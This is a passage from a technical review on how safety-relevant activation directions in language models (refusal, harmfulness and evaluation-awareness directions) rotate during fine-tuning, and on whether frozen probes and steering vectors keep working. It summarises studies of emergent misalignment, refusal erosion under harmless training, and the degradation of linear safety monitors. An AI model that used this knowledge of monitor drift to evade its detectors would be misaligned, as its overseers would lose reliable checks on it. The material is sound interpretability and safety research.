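If s is below c^(1/4), both cosines tend to zero, so in the limit the leading singular vectors of H̃ are orthogonal to the original ones. In terms of σ₁, the threshold is (nd)^(1/4).

For 200 prompts and d = 4,096, the threshold is 30 and ‖E‖ is about √4,096 + √200, or 78. The table compares the predicted angles with the bound from Wedin's theorem, which depends on ‖E‖ and the gap (here σ₁).

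| σ₁ | Limit from Wedin | Predicted turn of the PCA direction | Predicted turn of the left vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 90° | 90° |
| 64 | none | 46° | 18° |
| 128 | none | 27° | 7° |
| 256 | 26° | 14° | 3° |
| 640 | 8° | 6° | 1° |

The second row shows that a direction can survive random noise whose operator norm is larger than the direction's singular value. But Wedin's theorem correctly gives no bound in the third row, because ‖E‖ is more than half the gap and a non-random perturbation of that size could completely replace the first PCA direction.

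The last column gives the cosine between the prompts' old and refitted scores. At σ₁ = 128, the refitted direction has turned by 27 degrees, but the cosine between the scores is 0.99. Random noise can therefore noticeably change a PCA direction while the prompts' relative scores stay nearly the same after a refit.

### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, avoid the assumption that E is random. They measure how strongly E couples the leading singular vectors. Let r be the number of singular values above σₖ/2, and let x be the largest |uᵢᵀEvⱼ| with i and j up to r. If ‖E‖ is at most a quarter of the gap and the gap is at most a quarter of σₖ, their bound for rectangular matrices is

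sin θ ≤ 34((‖E‖/σₖ) log(6σ₁/Δ) + r²x/Δ).

This bound also holds for fine-tuning, but it improves on the classical bound only if x is much smaller than ‖E‖. Its constants also make it hard to use. Wedin's theorem already limits the turn to 19.5 degrees whenever ‖E‖ is at most a quarter of the gap. For the first direction, the new bound's first term alone is smaller than ‖E‖/Δ only if the gap is less than about 1/250 of σ₁. A smooth activation spectrum also makes r large. If σₖ falls as k^(−0.6), r is 15 for the top five directions, so the second term stays below 1 only if x is less than 1/7,600 of the gap. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the error scales in large matrices of low effective rank.

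Even independent noise can turn a direction systematically if it is stronger in some places than in others. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026) prove this for symmetric matrices in *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise*, and outline an extension to rectangular ones. In PCA, averaging H̃ᵀH̃ over independent noise with mean zero gives HᵀH plus a diagonal matrix of the total noise variance in each coordinate. If all the coordinates are equally noisy, this adds a multiple of the identity, which does not change the eigenvectors. Otherwise, the leading direction tilts towards the noisier coordinates. In the toy example, a noise variance of 100 in the first coordinate and none in the second would turn the leading eigenvector of this average matrix by 8 degrees. Liu and colleagues find that the bias disappears if one keeps every direction that carries signal, but can remain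 if one keeps only some of them.

*SuperPCA* (2026) addresses the case where several leading signals have similar strengths. It bounds the angle between a single true direction and a larger subspace computed from the data, which is enough if the old direction only has to stay within the top-k subspace.

### Fine-tuning displacements are concentrated

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured the structure of E directly. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. For each task, Chopra subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the tokens of held-out examples, centred the differences, and applied the SVD to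 a matrix with at most 2,000 of them as rows.

The first component held 68 to 89 per cent of the squared size of the centred displacement at layer 7, and 17 to 33 per cent at layer 22. In a matrix of independent random numbers with 2,000 rows and Gemma's 1,152 coordinates, the share would be about 0.3 per cent.

The ratio of the operator norm to the Frobenius norm is the square root of the largest component's share of the squared size. This ratio is between 0.82 and 0.94 at layer 7, and between 0.42 and 0.57 at layer 22. The earlier calculations took the Frobenius norm as the worst case for ‖E‖, which would overstate it by at most about a fifth at layer 7. The random displacement in the table above has a Frobenius norm of 905 but an operator norm of only 78. If one component held 79 per cent of its squared size, the share Chopra found for the sentence task at layer 7, its operator norm would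 be about 800.

The displacement can have this structure even when the cosine between old and new activations is high. Chopra's raw cosines never fell below 0.96, and they were at least 0.996 at layer 7, where the displacement was most concentrated.

The experiment has two limitations for predicting PCA directions. Its rows are tokens instead of prompts, so a change in a few massive activations could account for much of the first component, and Chopra doesn't report the shares without those activations. It also doesn't compare the displacement's main direction with the PCA directions of the original activations, so it doesn't show whether any of those PCA directions rotated.

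Chopra also reports that refusal training was the only task that disrupted more sparse autoencoder features at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). But the analysis selects ten features for each unusual direction it identifies, so these counts reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is weak evidence that safety training mainly changes early layers.

### The displacement depends on the prompt

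Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how activations change in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models when this happens. They used LoRA to train one model on risky financial advice and two copies of the other, one on the same advice and one on insecure code. They then measured the shift in each training prompt's activation and applied PCA to the shifts.

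The average training shift plus 128 principal components reconstructed much of the activation shift on evaluation prompts. With last-token activations, the cosine between the reconstructed and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. If the shifts had pointed in random directions, 128 components out of 5,120 coordinates would have given a cosine of only about 0.16. Part of this similarity comes from the average shift, though, which centring would remove.

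How fine-tuning shifts a prompt's activation depends on where that activation was before training, which is the kind of dependence that the random-noise results exclude. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each evaluation prompt's original activation overlapped with the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in how well they could reconstruct the prompt's shift, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. At layer 64, the last layer, the figures were 26 and 4 per cent.

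In the toy example, suppose safety training moves both harmful prompts by 6 units along the harm direction. After centring, this displacement has norm 6, but it only increases the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, so the topic direction doesn't turn. If the training data covers only chemistry and only the harmful chemistry prompt moves, the norm is smaller, 5.2, but the topic direction turns by 14.7 degrees. On average, chemistry prompts now score higher on harm than computing prompts, which makes the two directions correlated.

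### Safety-related directions are not separate

Unrelated training would be less likely to disturb a harmfulness direction if the model represented safety in a separate subspace. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

In one study of weight space, the candidate safety subspace was defined by the leading singular vectors of the change that alignment training had made to each weight matrix. The aligned models were then trained further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Neither kind of update was more concentrated in the candidate subspace than in a random subspace of the same dimension. Yet keeping only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace preserved more of the update's effect on mathematical skill or harmfulness than keeping an equally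 large random part. When 20 per cent of the training data was harmful, removing the part inside the candidate subspace reduced mathematical skill and harmfulness together.

In a comparison of activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and on two harmful prompt sets of the same size, the leading subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict. The subspaces for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics subspace. Training on a harmless task can therefore change activations along directions that are also prominent for safety-related prompts.

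Overlap between leading subspaces doesn't establish Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. In the toy example, the two harmful prompts differ along the topic direction, and so do the two harmless ones. The leading direction within each class is therefore the same, yet the harm direction separates the classes perfectly. The paper's experiments give a reason to expect coupling between useful training and a safety direction, but they don't measure how far that direction turns.

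### Two displacements of equal size

Cai and Zhang's general bound shows which parts of E can turn the kept subspace. They split E into four blocks, according to whether it acts within the kept directions, within the discarded ones, or between the two. Only the two coupling blocks appear in the numerator:

sin θ ≤ (αz₁₂ + βz₂₁)/(α² − β² − min(z₁₂², z₂₁²)).

The norms of the coupling blocks are z₁₂ = ‖UᵀEV⊥‖ and z₂₁ = ‖U⊥ᵀEV‖, which correspond to the two kinds of term in the first-order formula. The smallest singular value of UᵀH̃V, α, describes the strength of the kept part after training, and the largest singular value of U⊥ᵀH̃V⊥, β, describes the strength of the discarded part. The bound requires its denominator to be positive. The blocks that act only within one part affect the bound through α and β, so they can reduce the separation between α and β but cannot rotate the singular subspaces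 by themselves.

To compare two displacements of the same size, give the toy model a third coordinate that has the same value for all four prompts before training. The first displacement is

E = 5u₂v₂ᵀ + 5u₃v₃ᵀ.

It moves harmful and harmless prompts further apart along the harm direction, and it spreads the prompts along the new coordinate in a pattern unrelated to topic or harm. The second displacement is

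E = −2.5u₁v₁ᵀ + 4.33u₁v₂ᵀ + 4.33u₂v₁ᵀ + 2.5u₂v₂ᵀ.

It mixes topic and harm in both the prompts' scores and the directions.

| | First displacement | Second displacement |
|---|---|---|
| ‖E‖ | 5 | 5 |
| Distance each prompt moves | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Singular values after training | 20, 15, 5 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Actual turn of the topic direction | 0° | 30° |
| Wedin's limit from ‖E‖ and the mixed gap | none | 30° |
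| Wedin's limit from the residuals | 0° | 30° |
| Cai and Zhang's limit | 0° | 82° |

The two displacements have the same operator norm and Frobenius norm, and each prompt moves the same distance in both cases. The first has no coupling blocks, so the topic direction does not move. The second rotates the topic direction by the largest angle Wedin's theorem permits. A displacement like the second exists for any angle θ below 90 degrees. Rotating the first two left singular vectors and the first two right singular vectors by θ, while keeping the singular values, gives ‖E‖ = Δ sin θ. Hsu's 45-degree example is one such displacement.

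Cai and Zhang's bound is loose in the second case. They prove that it is within a constant factor of the best possible, but that factor makes a large difference at an angle of 30 degrees. Their bound improves on Wedin's when training only stretches the kept direction, as with 3u₁v₁ᵀ in the earlier table. The coupling blocks are then zero, so the bound is zero, whereas Wedin's residuals are both 3.

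### Rotating the whole space

Suppose training multiplies the activation matrix H by an orthogonal matrix Q, so that H̃ = HQ. The singular values and left singular vectors stay the same, but each PCA direction v becomes Qᵀv. If d is even, Q can rotate d/2 perpendicular planes by the same angle φ, which turns every direction in the space by φ. The individual PCA directions would then turn by φ regardless of the choice of k or the size of the gap between singular values.

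The displacement has norm 2σ₁ sin(φ/2). In the toy example, a rotation of 30 degrees gives a norm of 10.4, which exceeds the gap, so Wedin's theorem gives no useful bound. The problem is worse for lower components, because the norm grows with σ₁. In the earlier example with σ₁ = 100, σ₅ = 6 and σ₆ = 4, rotating everything by 1 degree produces a displacement of 1.7. That is more than half the gap of 2, so the theorem again gives no useful bound, although the top-five subspace turns by at most 1 degree.

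Comparing only the spectra would miss even a large rotation. The rotation also preserves distances and inner products between prompt representations, so any measure based on them would show no difference. A refitted probe would work as well as before. But a frozen difference-in-means direction would capture only cos φ of the separation between the class means, where φ is the angle between the old and new mean differences, and none at 90 degrees.

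If fine-tuning rotated every activation about the origin by the same angle φ, each prompt's new activation would have a cosine of cos φ with its old one. The cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 that Tsatsos measured under distillation would correspond to rotations of 38 to 16 degrees. They are low enough to allow such a rotation, but they don't show that one took place, because many other displacements would produce the same cosines.

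### The part of the displacement that matters

The coupling blocks distinguish these cases, but ‖E‖ does not. For the topic direction, both blocks are zero in the first equal-norm case and 4.33 in the second. For the 30-degree rotation of the toy activations, they are 10 and 5. By the first-order formula, a small coupling to a direction with a similar singular value can still matter more than a large coupling to a weak direction.

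The singular values must also keep their order, because if the second overtakes the first, the first PCA direction is replaced even when both coupling blocks are zero. A forecast from early checkpoints should therefore track the two coupling blocks and how close the second singular value is getting to the first. If ‖E‖ grows while both blocks stay small and the singular values stay well separated, training is changing the activations without rotating the kept subspace much.

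## How far directions turn during training and whether they still steer the model

To test the theory directly, a researcher would record activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, compute the gap and ‖E‖, and compare Wedin's limit with the measured turn of a PCA direction. There may be no published study of this kind for language models. None of the studies below computes a perturbation bound, and most track difference-in-means directions, whose stability doesn't depend on a gap between singular values. They test the theory only indirectly, but they show how far safety-related directions turn and what happens to the model's behaviour.

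### Turns after training on three tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the length and angle of a refusal direction, and the effect of ablating it, in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, one task after another. Such harmless training can weaken refusal, so they also tested replay, which mixes 500 safety-related examples into each task's data. One version, exposure, trains the model on ready-made responses to these examples, 70 per cent of which are refusals. The other, distillation, trains it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples.

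After each task, the researchers refitted the refusal direction as the difference in mean activations between 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts at one fixed layer. The table shows end-of-training averages over three task orders. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the refitted direction on 60 other harmful prompts.

| Model and training | Turn | Change in length | Harmful requests fulfilled | Refusals removed by ablation |
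|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | – | – | 52% | 42% |
| Tasks only | 43° | −28% | 70% | −29% |
| With exposure | 44° | −16% | 1% | 19% |
| With distillation | 13° | +1% | 47% | 32% |
| With both | 16° | −1% | 7% | 30% |
| Llama, original | – | – | 6% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 27° | −12% | 38% | 65% |
| With exposure | 34° | −9% | 1% | 6% |
| With distillation | 6° | +1% | 5% | 71% |
| With both | 7° | 0% | 1% | 54% |

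The negative entry means ablation slightly increased refusal. That model refused only about 9 of the 60 prompts, so the increase is two or three prompts.

These figures allow a check on the bound for a difference in means. Let r be the difference between the class means before training and r + δ the difference afterwards. The distance from r to the line through r + δ is ‖r‖ sin θ, which cannot exceed ‖δ‖, so

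sin θ ≤ ‖δ‖/‖r‖.

The reported lengths and cosines determine ‖δ‖. For Mistral trained on the tasks only, ‖δ‖ is 68 per cent of ‖r‖, which limits the turn to 42.5 degrees, almost exactly the measured angle. In all eight trained cases, the limit exceeds the measured turn by less than one degree.

The close agreement mostly follows from geometry, because the bound is loose only when much of δ lengthens or shortens r without turning it, and the lengths changed too little for that. The bound also requires the later model's class means, so it can't predict how far a direction will turn. But it shows why the earlier guarantee for a difference in means is loose. That guarantee replaces ‖δ‖ with the largest value that ‖E‖ allows, and most displacements aren't concentrated enough on the class means to reach it.

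The turns are comparable to the 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured for harm directions. The size of the turn is a poor guide to safety. On Mistral, training on the tasks alone turned the direction by nearly the same angle as training with exposure, but the model fulfilled 70 per cent of the harmful requests after training on the tasks alone and 1 per cent after training with exposure. Distillation kept the direction close to its original position and preserved most of the original model's harmful compliance.

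### Shifts between training stages

Two studies of OLMo 3, a model family whose developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, found that most of the turning after pretraining happens when supervised fine-tuning begins.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents whether the model is being tested. They took the difference in mean activations over 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the directions from later training stages in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one, which correspond to turns of 44 and 34 degrees. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training all had cosines of at least 0.998 with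 one another, a difference of less than 4 degrees.

Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from initialisation to the final instruction-tuned version. They fitted one direction for harm in general and one for each of seven categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, using 1,000 harmful prompts per category. All the directions came from layer 15.

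The cosines between checkpoints formed three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Directions changed gradually within a block and much faster at its boundaries. The largest single shift was between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. Uneven checkpoint spacing, 1,000 steps at first and 100,000 later, could explain some of the apparent jumps, but Maruyama and Pace also found block boundaries where the spacing was even. They don't know how many steps separate the base model from the fine-tuned one, so the shift between them may be large only because the interval is long.

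The pattern was nearly identical for all seven categories. The average activation for harmless prompts also moved at the same times as the averages for harmful ones. This suggests that training changed the whole representation space, as a rotation would, rather than one concept at a time. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single rotation or other simple map explains most of the change. If one did, someone could fit it on unlabelled prompts and use it to carry every old direction over to the new model.

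The training method also affects how a direction turns. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B base models to refuse harmful requests using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either did to the direction from reasoning data. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72, which means the angle between them grew from 37 to 44 degrees.

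Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objective, but the data may also account for part of them. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its dataset had 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other methods.

They also estimated sampling noise by refitting the directions on resampled prompts. The refitted directions had cosines above 0.9 with the original fit, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where the cosines were 0.7 to 0.8. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 46 degrees, so in those layers a large measured turn could be mostly noise.

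### How fast directions turn

The earlier estimates of how long a direction lasts assumed that the displacement grows in proportion to either the number of steps or its square root. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides a qualitative test. They used LoRA to train LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models for ten passes through 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues. At intervals they refitted the refusal direction at every layer and plotted its cosine with the original.

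The direction turned throughout training in all three models, but it turned most in the first epoch and only a little in the last five. In the two Llama models, the turn tended to be larger in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but still large in the deep ones.

If displacement grew linearly, 10 per cent of the final total would occur in the first epoch and 50 per cent in the last five. With square-root growth, the figures would be 32 and 29 per cent, which fits the description much better. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start produces large updates, and a falling learning rate would also slow the growth, so the better fit doesn't mean that the training steps behave like a random walk.

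*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) tracks drift over the course of training and, of these studies, comes closest to measuring the quantity in Wedin's theorem. It represents refusal as a subspace of several directions, estimates that subspace again at later checkpoints, and compares the two subspaces using their principal angles. The drift score is one minus the average cosine of these angles. The measured angle in the table is the angle that would give the reported score if all the principal angles were equal.

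If the displacement grows at right angles to the old direction while the part along that direction stays constant, the tangent of the angle is proportional to the displacement. The last two columns show the angles forecast under this assumption from the first measurement, at step 100.

| Step | Drift score | Measured angle | Linear forecast | Square-root forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 22° | – | – |
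| 200 | 0.13 | 30° | 38° | 29° |
| 400 | 0.19 | 36° | 58° | 38° |
| 700 | 0.25 | 41° | 70° | 46° |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 46° | 76° | 51° |

The square-root forecast is accurate up to step 200 and somewhat too high later. The linear forecast is far too high throughout. With a limit of 30 degrees, a researcher who assumed linear growth would refit at about step 146, but the measured angle didn't reach the limit until about step 214. Refitting that early wastes some work but keeps the direction within the limit.

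This is one run of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it probably didn't change the model's weights. The figures at step 1,000 match the ones Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report elsewhere for ReFT, a method that leaves the weights fixed and learns edits to the activations. Fitting error could also make the growth look slower than it was. If refitting the subspace on an unchanged model gave an angle of several degrees, that error would inflate the value at step 100, and later values would be smaller multiples of it.

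The turn also varied by layer. It was largest at layer 16 (46 degrees) and about 38 degrees at layers 8 and 24. Du and colleagues instead found the strongest turning in deeper layers of their Llama models, so it isn't safe to assume that directions from a particular depth will last longest.

Neither time course includes a change of training stage. The OLMo results suggest that such a change can turn a direction much further than a forecast from the previous stage would predict.

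### Does holding the direction in place preserve refusal?

Du and colleagues argue that models become less safe partly because their refusal directions turn, as do Asif and Mohammadi Amiri. In the 1,000-step run above, which used standard fine-tuning without protecting refusal, attack success rose from 7 to 41 per cent as the subspace turned. In Du and colleagues' experiments, ten epochs of harmless training raised average attack success from 6 to 61 per cent in LLaMA2, from 6 to 71 per cent in LLaMA3 and from 19 to 69 per cent in Qwen2.

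Two quantities that both change during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other, so each group also intervened to test for causation. Du and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the training examples' scores along the original refusal direction. A mild penalty throughout training lowered attack success to 29 per cent in LLaMA2 and 36 per cent in Qwen2, but only to 63 per cent in LLaMA3. In all three models, accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its level under ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also kept the refitted direction closer to the original.

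Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's training method, RefusalGuard, penalises the part of each learned edit that lies in the original refusal subspace. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting reduced the drift score from 0.31 to 0.05 and attack success from 41 to 7 per cent, but it also lowered performance on other tasks by 3 percentage points.

These interventions affect more than the direction's angle. If training shifted every activation by the same amount against the refusal direction, the direction would not turn, but both penalties would still resist the shift. The results therefore support keeping activations in place along the refusal direction, but they do not show that its rotation causes the harm. In the replay experiment, the model became safer while its refusal direction turned by 44 degrees. Holding a direction in place tends to preserve the model's existing behaviour, so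 it is useful only if that behaviour was good.

### Whether a direction still acts on the model

An old direction v can lose some of its steering effect simply because it no longer points along the refitted direction. If the angle between them is θ, adding αv moves the activation by only α cos θ along the refitted direction. It also moves the activation by α sin θ perpendicular to that direction, which may have other effects. Ablation loses a larger fraction of its effect. If an activation has a component c along the refitted direction and nothing else, removing its component along v leaves c sin²θ along the refitted direction.

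When a direction has turned 44 degrees, adding the old vector v still gives 72 per cent of the intended push, but ablating v leaves 48 per cent of the component along the new direction. A larger α can make up for the weaker push, but it also moves the activation further sideways. Ablating v again changes nothing, because the activation no longer has a component along v.

Maruyama and Pace took harmfulness directions from six checkpoints, added them to the final model's activations at strengths from −2 to 2, and measured how often the model refused questions, some harmful and some harmless. Without steering, it refused about 31 per cent. Directions from the earliest checkpoints often made the output incoherent, and they didn't control refusal reliably even when scaled relative to the length of the activations. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed refusal in the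 expected way, but modestly. Those from any post-training checkpoint had much larger effects, even at low strengths.

Steering the model towards harmfulness could make it refuse almost everything, but steering it away reduced refusal only a little. Harmfulness therefore seems to be one of several inputs to refusal, and a direction can causally affect a behaviour without being able to both induce and suppress it.

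The largest turn is between the pretraining and post-training directions, which could explain part of the difference between them, but not why steering strength changes when the direction stays the same. Heidari and colleagues found that steering along the evaluation direction had a larger effect after each post-training stage and that the effect became concentrated in fewer layers, although the direction turned by less than 4 degrees. They scaled each push to the average length of the activations, so longer activations alone wouldn't produce a larger relative push. More likely, the later layers had changed their response to the push.

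In the replay experiment, by contrast, ablating the refitted direction had little effect after exposure. Llama refused essentially all of the 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its own refusal direction removed only 6 per cent of those refusals, down from 69 per cent in the original model. After the first of the three tasks, ablation already removed only 3 per cent. Across three random seeds, ablation removed close to 6 per cent of refusals with exposure and 69 per cent with distillation. In a smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, it also removed fewer refusals after exposure (15 per cent) than after distillation (59 per cent).

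Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that this doesn't prove refusal has spread over many directions. Refusal might depend on a different single direction, or on one that a different layer would reveal. They ablated the refitted direction, so the failure isn't due to using an outdated one. A frozen direction 34 degrees away probably wouldn't work better.

### Why detecting and steering favour different directions

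Steering depends on how the later layers respond to a change in the activations, while a detector depends only on how activations vary at the chosen layer. If g is the gradient of some behaviour with respect to the activation, a small push αv changes the behaviour by about α g·v, so a push of fixed length has the most effect along g. This need not be the direction that best separates the two classes of prompts.

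Suppose harmful prompts score on average 1 higher than harmless ones on each of two coordinates. Within each class, the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The later layers use only the first coordinate to decide whether to refuse.

| Direction | AUC as a detector | Effect of a unit push on refusal |
|---|---|---|
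| Best linear detector, about (0.01, 1) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Difference in means, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Best steering direction, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The best detector relies almost entirely on the second, less noisy coordinate, which the later layers don't use. The difference in means is a compromise because it doesn't correct for the noise in each coordinate. Fine-tuning can change either column without changing the other. If it adds noise to the second coordinate, the detector gets worse and steering is unaffected. If it makes the later layers use the second coordinate instead, the best detector also becomes a good steering direction, even though the activations at the chosen layer haven't changed.

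In an earlier version of their report, Maruyama and Pace froze directions from several OLMo checkpoints and used them as detectors on all the others. The direction from the untrained network eventually reached a high AUC on later checkpoints, even though directions from that period couldn't reliably steer the final model. Maruyama and Pace think this direction picked up individual words that differ between the harmful and harmless datasets. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked as detectors throughout pretraining but deteriorated after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages. Directions became useful for steering at roughly the same point, but a high AUC alone would have been a misleading sign that a direction could steer the model.

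Heidari and colleagues found a direction that steers a behaviour but doesn't predict when that behaviour occurs without steering. They used another language model to score how clearly each response expressed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. Across 1,000 prompts, the rank correlation between this score and the prompt's projection onto the evaluation direction never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about the same as for random directions. Yet adding the direction during generation raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

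At least 93.9 per cent of unsteered responses scored zero, leaving so little variation that even a good predictor would be unlikely to correlate strongly with the scores. The weak correlation is a reason to test steering separately, but it is not strong evidence that the model's internal distinction is unrelated to what it writes.

How well steering works also depends on how the layers are chosen. Nguyen and colleagues steered at five layers, selecting either those where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations or those where swapping in activations from a harmless prompt had the greatest effect on refusal. In the Gemma model trained on reasoning data, the first method worked better, even though the second measures causal influence. The first lowered attack success from 36 to 17 per cent, and the second from 38 to 33 per cent.

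This doesn't show that separation is a better guide than causal influence. The layers with the longest directions came earlier in the network, so more layers after them could respond. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so the same push was relatively larger in the earlier layers. Swapping an entire activation is also a different intervention from adding one vector. Researchers should therefore test a frozen direction at the exact layer and strength, and with the exact operation, they intend to use.

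### Steering built into the weights

A developer can also make steering permanent. To build in the ablation of a direction v, one replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W.

The edited matrices' outputs have no component along v. If later training adds an update δW, that component becomes vᵀδW z for an input z, so the ablation lasts only if this value stays small.

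Undoing the edit to a matrix takes the update δW = vvᵀW, which has rank one. A rank-one LoRA adapter on each edited matrix can therefore undo the edit completely, so low-rank training does not by itself protect the edit. Whether training does undo it depends on the data. An update in a random direction would have only about 1/√d of its size along v, or 1.6 per cent for d = 4,096. But if writing along v reduces the training loss, gradient updates will push the weights towards doing so.

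An edit can also remain in the weights but lose its effect. If a developer permanently adds αv to a layer's output, later training may leave that term unchanged but alter how the following layers respond to it. Comparing the weights would suggest that the steering is intact, and only a behavioural test would show that it no longer works.

None of these studies edits a direction into the weights and then fine-tunes the model, so they don't show how quickly such steering fades. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues tested a version of their method that applies a strong penalty only in the first epochs and then trains without it. Attack success at the end was 20 per cent in LLaMA2, compared with 61 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The corresponding rates were 38 and 71 per cent in LLaMA3, and 34 and 69 per cent in Qwen2. Protection from early training partly survived later training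 without the penalty, perhaps because the largest updates come early. This is weak evidence about edits made after training, because they would undergo the large early updates of the next run.

### The same direction can come to mean something else

The inputs that activate a direction can change even if its angle doesn't. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri measured something close to this by projecting harmful prompts onto four fixed directions that span the original model's refusal subspace. In the original model, the projections were spread about evenly across the four directions, with average shares of 26, 25, 24 and 25 per cent. After ReFT training, the shares were 46, 23, 17 and 14 per cent. Because the directions were fixed, comparing their angles before and after training could not have detected this change. The averages don't show which prompts changed or whether the first direction had acquired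 a new meaning, but a label based on the inputs that used to activate it would need checking.

The earlier toy example, in which training swaps two chemistry prompts, is an extreme case. The PCA directions, which are the right singular vectors, don't turn, but the left singular vectors, which list the prompts' scores, do. The scores on the harm direction are 5, −5, 5 and −5 before the swap and −5, 5, 5 and −5 afterwards. These two lists are perpendicular, so the left singular vector for that direction turns by 90 degrees.

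This suggests a check that needs no labels. One can run the same prompts through both models, score them on the frozen direction, centre the two lists of scores and compute their cosine. A low value means that the direction now ranks or spaces the prompts differently, and the prompts whose scores changed most are worth reading first. A high value is reassuring only for the kinds of prompts in the set, and a steering test is still needed to show whether the model uses the direction in the same way.

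## Whether an old direction still works as a detector

A frozen probe can fail because its scores no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, or because its threshold is wrong even though the ranking still holds. The angle between the old direction and a refitted one is a rough guide to the ranking but a poor guide to the threshold, which can be wrong even if the direction hasn't changed.

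### From an angle to an AUC

Suppose the later model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. Their centres are d′σ apart, where d′ is the class separation.

The best linear detector scores prompts along the line through the two centres. The difference between a random harmful prompt's score and a random harmless one's is then normally distributed with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2σ, because the two variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

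AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Projecting both clouds onto a frozen direction at an angle θ to that line leaves their spread at σ, because they are round, but shrinks the distance between their centres from d′σ to d′σ cos θ. The AUC therefore becomes Φ(d′ cos θ/√2).

An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. After a turn of 30 degrees, the separation along the frozen direction is 87 per cent of this, or 1.81, and the AUC falls to 0.90.

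| Turn | Separation kept | AUC if a refit gives 0.93 | AUC if a refit gives 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 0.921 | 0.987 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| 35° | 82% | 0.887 | 0.972 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.852 | 0.950 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.770 | 0.878 |

Under these assumptions, rotating the direction by 30 degrees lowers AUC by at most 0.035, whatever the starting AUC. Lowering it by 0.05 requires a rotation of at least about 36 degrees.

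### Old probes on eight newer models

Tsatsos compared this prediction with measurements on the successors of four base models. The probes were logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, trained on prompts from XSTest. Its 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", use the same alarming words as its 200 unsafe ones. Tsatsos fitted each probe on some types of prompt and tested it on others, first on the base model and then, unchanged, on a distilled and an instruction-tuned successor.

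| Successor | Turn | AUC on the base model | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC | cos θ | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 86% | 95% |
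| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 83% | 91% |
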